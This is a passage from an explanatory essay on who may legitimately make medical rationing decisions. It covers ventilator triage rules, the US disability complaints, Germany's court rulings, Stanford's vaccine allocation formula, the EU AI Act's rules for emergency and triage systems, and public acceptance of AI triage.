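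Triage scores haven't passed that test yet, because the ventilator studies didn't compare them with doctors' unaided judgement. Under the outcome view, somebody also has to choose the outcome. A hospital could try to save the most lives, save the most years of life, or give every group an equal chance, and more data won't settle which it should do.

The *procedure view* starts from that disagreement. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed it in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), where they wrote about American health insurers that refused to pay for some treatments. Reasonable people can agree that limits are necessary and still disagree about the principles behind them. Daniels and Sabin concluded that people have reason to accept a limit if the insurer reached it in a fair way. They called their standard *accountability for reasonableness*, and it has four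 conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Can a hospital meet it in a ten-minute refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can find out the decision and the reasons for it | Yes, if it published the rule beforehand |
| Relevant reasons | Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources | Yes, if the team goes by the chance of survival |
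| Appeal and revision | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it | Hardly ever for this patient |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the other conditions hold | Yes, but mostly afterwards |

Publicity lets outsiders test a rule. Mills recounts in *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines* that critics of SOFA could calculate how many ventilators it would give to Black and White patients. The relevance condition is harder to apply because fair-minded people disagree about borderline reasons such as age.

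On the *democratic view*, the refusal was legitimate if the people affected by the rule were represented in the body that authorised it. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that when people disagree about justice, the way to treat them publicly as equals is to give them an equal say. The patient's family may hate the rule, but they had the same chance as everyone else to influence it.

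A majority may neglect a small minority, such as people with severe disabilities. Parliaments also rarely vote on anything as specific as a cutoff score. Authorisation usually passes from a general law to an agency or a hospital, and it weakens at each step. If a software supplier picks the alert threshold and no public official ever reviews it, the threshold may have no authorisation at all.

### A refusal that nobody can appeal

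The ten-minute refusal is hardest for the procedure view, because an appeal has to happen before the patient dies. A rule can have good average results however fast a team applies it, and a parliament can authorise the rule years in advance.

Defenders of the procedure view can reply that people should agree on the rules beforehand and review the decisions afterwards. New York's 2015 ventilator guideline takes roughly this approach. It allows immediate appeals only on procedural or technical grounds, for example that the team overlooked a clinical criterion. Other complaints go to a periodic review of past decisions, which can lead to changes in the rule.

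This division makes sense because a quick check can catch a wrong blood test but can't resolve whether age should count. The quick checks also look feasible on paper. On the worst day of the New York City simulation, 29 people lost their ventilators. If two clinicians spent half an hour on each case, the checks would take 29 working hours in total, or about two and a half 12-hour shifts. That is a lot for a hospital already short of staff, but not unreasonable. Patients facing removal from a ventilator also have more time to appeal than those refused one, since they can stay on it while somebody checks.

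A later review cannot help a patient who has already died. It can only give the family an account of what happened and protect future patients. The reviewers also have to estimate how many of the patients who were refused ventilators would have survived with one, based on similar patients who got them.

The right to decide therefore depends mostly on people agreeing to the rules beforehand. The usual argument is that people who don't know whether they will fall ill, or how badly, have reason to accept a rule that gives everyone the best chance. But some people already know how a rule will treat them. A man with muscular dystrophy knows he will be refused under a plan that excludes his diagnosis, and he has little reason to accept that plan unless people like him had a say in it.

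### Disability complaints in the United States

Disability groups made this objection in March 2020, when they complained to the Office for Civil Rights at the US health department about rationing plans in Washington, Alabama, Kansas, Tennessee and other states. The office enforces federal laws against discrimination in health care. Alabama's plan, which dated from 2010, counted severe intellectual disability and dementia against patients who needed a ventilator. Tennessee's plan excluded people with some advanced neuromuscular diseases.

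On 28 March the office warned hospitals and states not to deny care based on stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgements about a disabled person's relative worth. Alabama withdrew its criteria by 8 April. Pennsylvania removed a rule that gave patients lower priority if they had particular conditions, Tennessee dropped its blanket exclusions in June, and Utah agreed in August to consider short-term survival instead of long-term life expectancy.

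Some changes affected how staff calculate a score. Tennessee's revised plan told hospitals to make reasonable modifications to SOFA for disabled patients. SOFA's brain subscore comes from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to five of its 15 points for speech. A fully alert person who has never been able to speak gets only one of those five, for a total of 11, which SOFA converts into two points of brain failure. If the patient's other organs score 6, those two points raise the total to 8, and New York's rule moves the patient from the top priority group to the middle one because of a lifelong speech disability.

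The complaints are good evidence that people can settle rules beforehand. Within weeks, the complaints led to changes in plans that no hospital in those states had yet used to refuse a ventilator. But they worked only where advocates could read the plan, and in 2020 Piscitello and colleagues found publicly available guidance in just 26 states.

The legal basis was also partly democratic, because Congress had banned disability discrimination in the Rehabilitation Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Affordable Care Act. An agency applied those general bans to triage, but it closed these cases by agreement, so no court decided exactly what a plan may contain. If Hermsen and colleagues are right about the law, this uncertainty probably encouraged states to remove more criteria from their plans than they had to, including age. No legislature chose that caution, which could harm patients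 of all ages.

### Germany's two rulings

In Germany, the same kind of dispute went to the highest court twice. Nine people, most of them with severe disabilities, complained in 2020 that parliament had done nothing to protect them if intensive care beds ran out. No law covered that situation, and hospitals relied on non-binding recommendations from DIVI, an association of intensive care and emergency specialists.

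The complainants argued that only a parliamentary process would let the people affected have influence, and that only a law could guarantee criteria open to objective review. The Federal Constitutional Court sided with them on the central point in its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021). Germany's constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The judges held that this also obliges the legislature to protect disabled people against discrimination by others when their lives are at stake and they can't protect themselves, and that Parliament had violated this duty by doing nothing.

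The judges did not object to ranking patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, but they did object to using long-term life expectancy, because people with a shorter expected life would then regularly lose out. DIVI's recommendations listed other illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor prognosis, and the judges feared that doctors would treat disability itself as such a sign. A frailty scale designed for other purposes could easily add to this risk, since disabled people who need help with daily tasks may be rated as frail even if their chance of survival is good.

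The Federal Constitutional Court left the remedy largely to parliament, which could set criteria, require several people to agree on each decision, make doctors document their reasons, or improve their training. But parliament had to leave room for fast decisions and the judgement of the treating doctors.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Under the law, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes it, doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care normally had to examine the patient independently and agree. Nobody could take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

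Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the law, and the court declared it void in an order published in November 2025. The judges found that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, which includes choosing a treatment. Only a valid law can justify such a restriction, and this one was invalid because the constitution leaves it to the federal states to regulate triage. According to the Library of Congress, two of the eight judges dissented. Ärztekammer Bremen, the medical association in Bremen, welcomed the result in a press release, *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom to choose treatments is highly valued", 2025).

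The 2025 ruling was about which legislature may set triage rules, not whether doctors' judgement should prevail over democratic control. The judges didn't rule on whether the content of section 5c was acceptable, and the duty from 2021 still stands. The 16 states can pass similar rules, and in April 2026 the German Disability Council was still calling on them to do so (Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*). Without such rules, doctors in a new crisis would again have little beyond professional recommendations to go on.

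The democratic process gave disabled people a strong hearing but did not produce a lasting rule. The American complaints led to changes much faster because the relevant laws and an agency to enforce them already existed.

Section 5c also meant that fewer lives could be saved, which its supporters should acknowledge. Parliament told doctors to go by patients' chances of short-term survival but barred them from considering age, one of the better predictors of it in COVID-19 patients. The effect of the ban on reallocating ventilators is less clear. The New York City simulation suggests that a ban might have saved more lives than the original guideline but would probably have saved fewer than the researchers' revised rule.

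The Deutscher Behindertenrat wants to go further. It argues that when several patients have a real chance of surviving, nobody should compare those chances, because doing so invites discrimination. That leaves a random draw or the order of arrival. With one bed and two patients whose chances are 80% and 20%, a draw saves 0.5 lives on average, while choosing the patient with the better chance saves 0.8. When the chances are 55% and 50%, the difference is only 0.025, and a biased estimate could easily reverse the ranking. A reasonable compromise would be to rank patients only when the gap between their chances is large, as New York's wide priority groups crudely do.

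### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had 5,000 doses for its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations and used a formula to choose which staff would get them. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident doctors and fellows made the list, New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reports. Many of the residents, who are doctors in training, were treating COVID-19 patients every day. Some senior doctors on the list had worked from home since March.

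Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, explain that people wrote the formula by hand, without machine learning. It combined age, variables about a person's job and public health guidance. According to a chief resident's email obtained by ProPublica, residents lost out because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation (Talking Points Memo's *Only seven of Stanford's first 5,000 vaccines were designated for medical residents*). Residents rotate between departments, so none was recorded as their location. Longo warns of the same effect in disaster response, where a system that helps only the people in its data misses needs that are hard to measure.

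Ross and Brodwin suggest that the formula aimed to prevent deaths more than infections, which favours older staff. But that goal doesn't justify the result. What matters for preventing deaths is

risk of death from work = chance of infection at work × chance of death if infected

Suppose, using invented figures, that a 68-year-old doctor who works from home has a 0.1% chance of catching the virus through work and a 2% chance of dying if infected. The doctor's risk of dying from an infection caught at work is 2 in 100,000. A 30-year-old resident with a 20% chance of infection at work and a 0.03% chance of dying if infected has a risk of 6 in 100,000. The resident should come first even if the only goal is to prevent deaths. A formula that adds points for age without checking whether someone meets patients would put the older doctor first.

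On 18 December, Stanford's resident doctors protested at the hospital giving the first vaccinations. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that a director, Tim Morrison, told them "our algorithm…clearly didn't work". Stanford apologised the same day, and took complete responsibility in a statement covered by Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). Within a week it had a new method that gave more weight to exposure to COVID-19 in clinical work, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

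Morrison's explanation was wrong in an important way, because the formula worked as written. People chose the variables, weighted them, and sent out the offers without checking who was on the list. Andrew Beam, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have checked by asking staff to enter their job, age and level of training, and would quickly have seen how few residents qualified.

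Leaders may even have known in time to fix the mistake. SorryWatch's *Why would we second guess the algorithm*, a blog post about the apology, reports that the administration had realised its mistake by Tuesday 15 December, three days before the first injections. If so, the people who decided to keep the list knew it was flawed and can't blame the formula for that decision.

Responsibility for a rule is best assigned to the people who could have changed it. The committee that wrote the formula is responsible for leaving out exposure. The leaders who adopted it are responsible for not looking at the results and, if the blog is right, for going ahead anyway. The staff who sent the emails had little power over the formula or the decision to adopt it. At Stanford, the blame fell at first on the formula, which can't be held accountable.

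Machine learning would divide responsibility further but not remove it. A hospital that buys a model may not know its weights, as with Epic's sepsis software, and the supplier is then responsible for how it was built. But the hospital still chooses the threshold and what the model is used for, and it can count who would get what before anyone acts on the result. At Stanford, counting the vaccine allocations by job title would have been enough to reveal the problem.

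Stanford's residents could appeal because they had time, were organised and educated, and could attract reporters. They wrote to the leadership on 17 December, protested the next day, and had a new plan by Christmas. A patient who is denied a ventilator, or a caller waiting for an ambulance, has none of these advantages and depends on others having checked the rule beforehand.

### Emergency systems under the EU AI Act

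The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances or set priorities among them, or to triage emergency patients. These systems are legal, but their suppliers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

Under the Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A European city would therefore find it hard to justify undisclosed prompts like Seattle's, which worried researchers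 quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle's AI use in 911 calls* (2026).

These are sensible requirements, but the Act doesn't say how many overseers a service needs in a surge, so a service staffed only for ordinary days could look compliant. Longo argues that oversight rules in general can end up showing control on paper without supporting anyone's judgement. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for triage, although Germany's section 5c had one.

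There is also an exception for emergencies. If people's lives are in specific and imminent danger, civil protection authorities may put a high-risk system into service before getting the usual authorisation, as long as they apply for it during or soon after use. If the regulator refuses, they have to stop at once and discard the results, but that can't change where the system has already sent ambulances. The exception could help in a disaster nobody planned for, but it also permits the use of an unapproved system in the conditions where distribution shift is most likely.

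The Act's biggest gap may be its definition of AI, which isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. London's 1992 dispatch software, New York's SOFA groups and Stanford's formula would probably all fall outside it, even though they did, or could have done, as much harm as a learned model. A patient refused a ventilator has the same interest in a fair rule whether a programmer wrote it or a computer fitted it to data.

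The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and delayed them. The new date for emergency call, dispatch and triage systems is 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Some hospital triage software may come under the later date because it is also a medical device.

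### Do people accept AI triage?

People are divided, and most of the evidence comes from hypothetical questions about medicine in general. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI for their care. AI has become much more familiar since then, so the figure may be out of date.

The closest evidence on rationing concerns organ transplants. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger et al., 2023) surveyed 172 people in Britain, about 69% of whom found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but worried that it would dehumanise care and miss important details. They valued accuracy and impartiality more than empathy or being able to understand the decision. The sample was small, and a transplant list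 is more orderly than an overcrowded emergency department.

Other experiments found more resistance. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which people disliked machines making such decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the outcome was good. Limiting the machine to advice showed some promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. In one experiment in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a person would do it and 26% when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same. In another experiment, the resistance disappeared when AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

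People seem to care more about human responsibility than about explanation. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 Danes to choose between hypothetical uses of AI in hospitals. Whether a doctor had final responsibility accounted for about 47% of the differences in their choices, compared with 27% for whether the system's decisions could be explained and 15% for whether it had been tested for discrimination.

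These respondents had not just been refused anything, and being refused changes people's views. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told online workers that an algorithm had decided for or against them. The workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than hearing that it was strongly biased against some groups. Surveys of healthy people are therefore likely to overstate how many patients would accept the same system after it refused them help.

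People can accept a decision that isn't legitimate. For example, a doctor's name on it may reassure them whether or not the doctor has time to check it.
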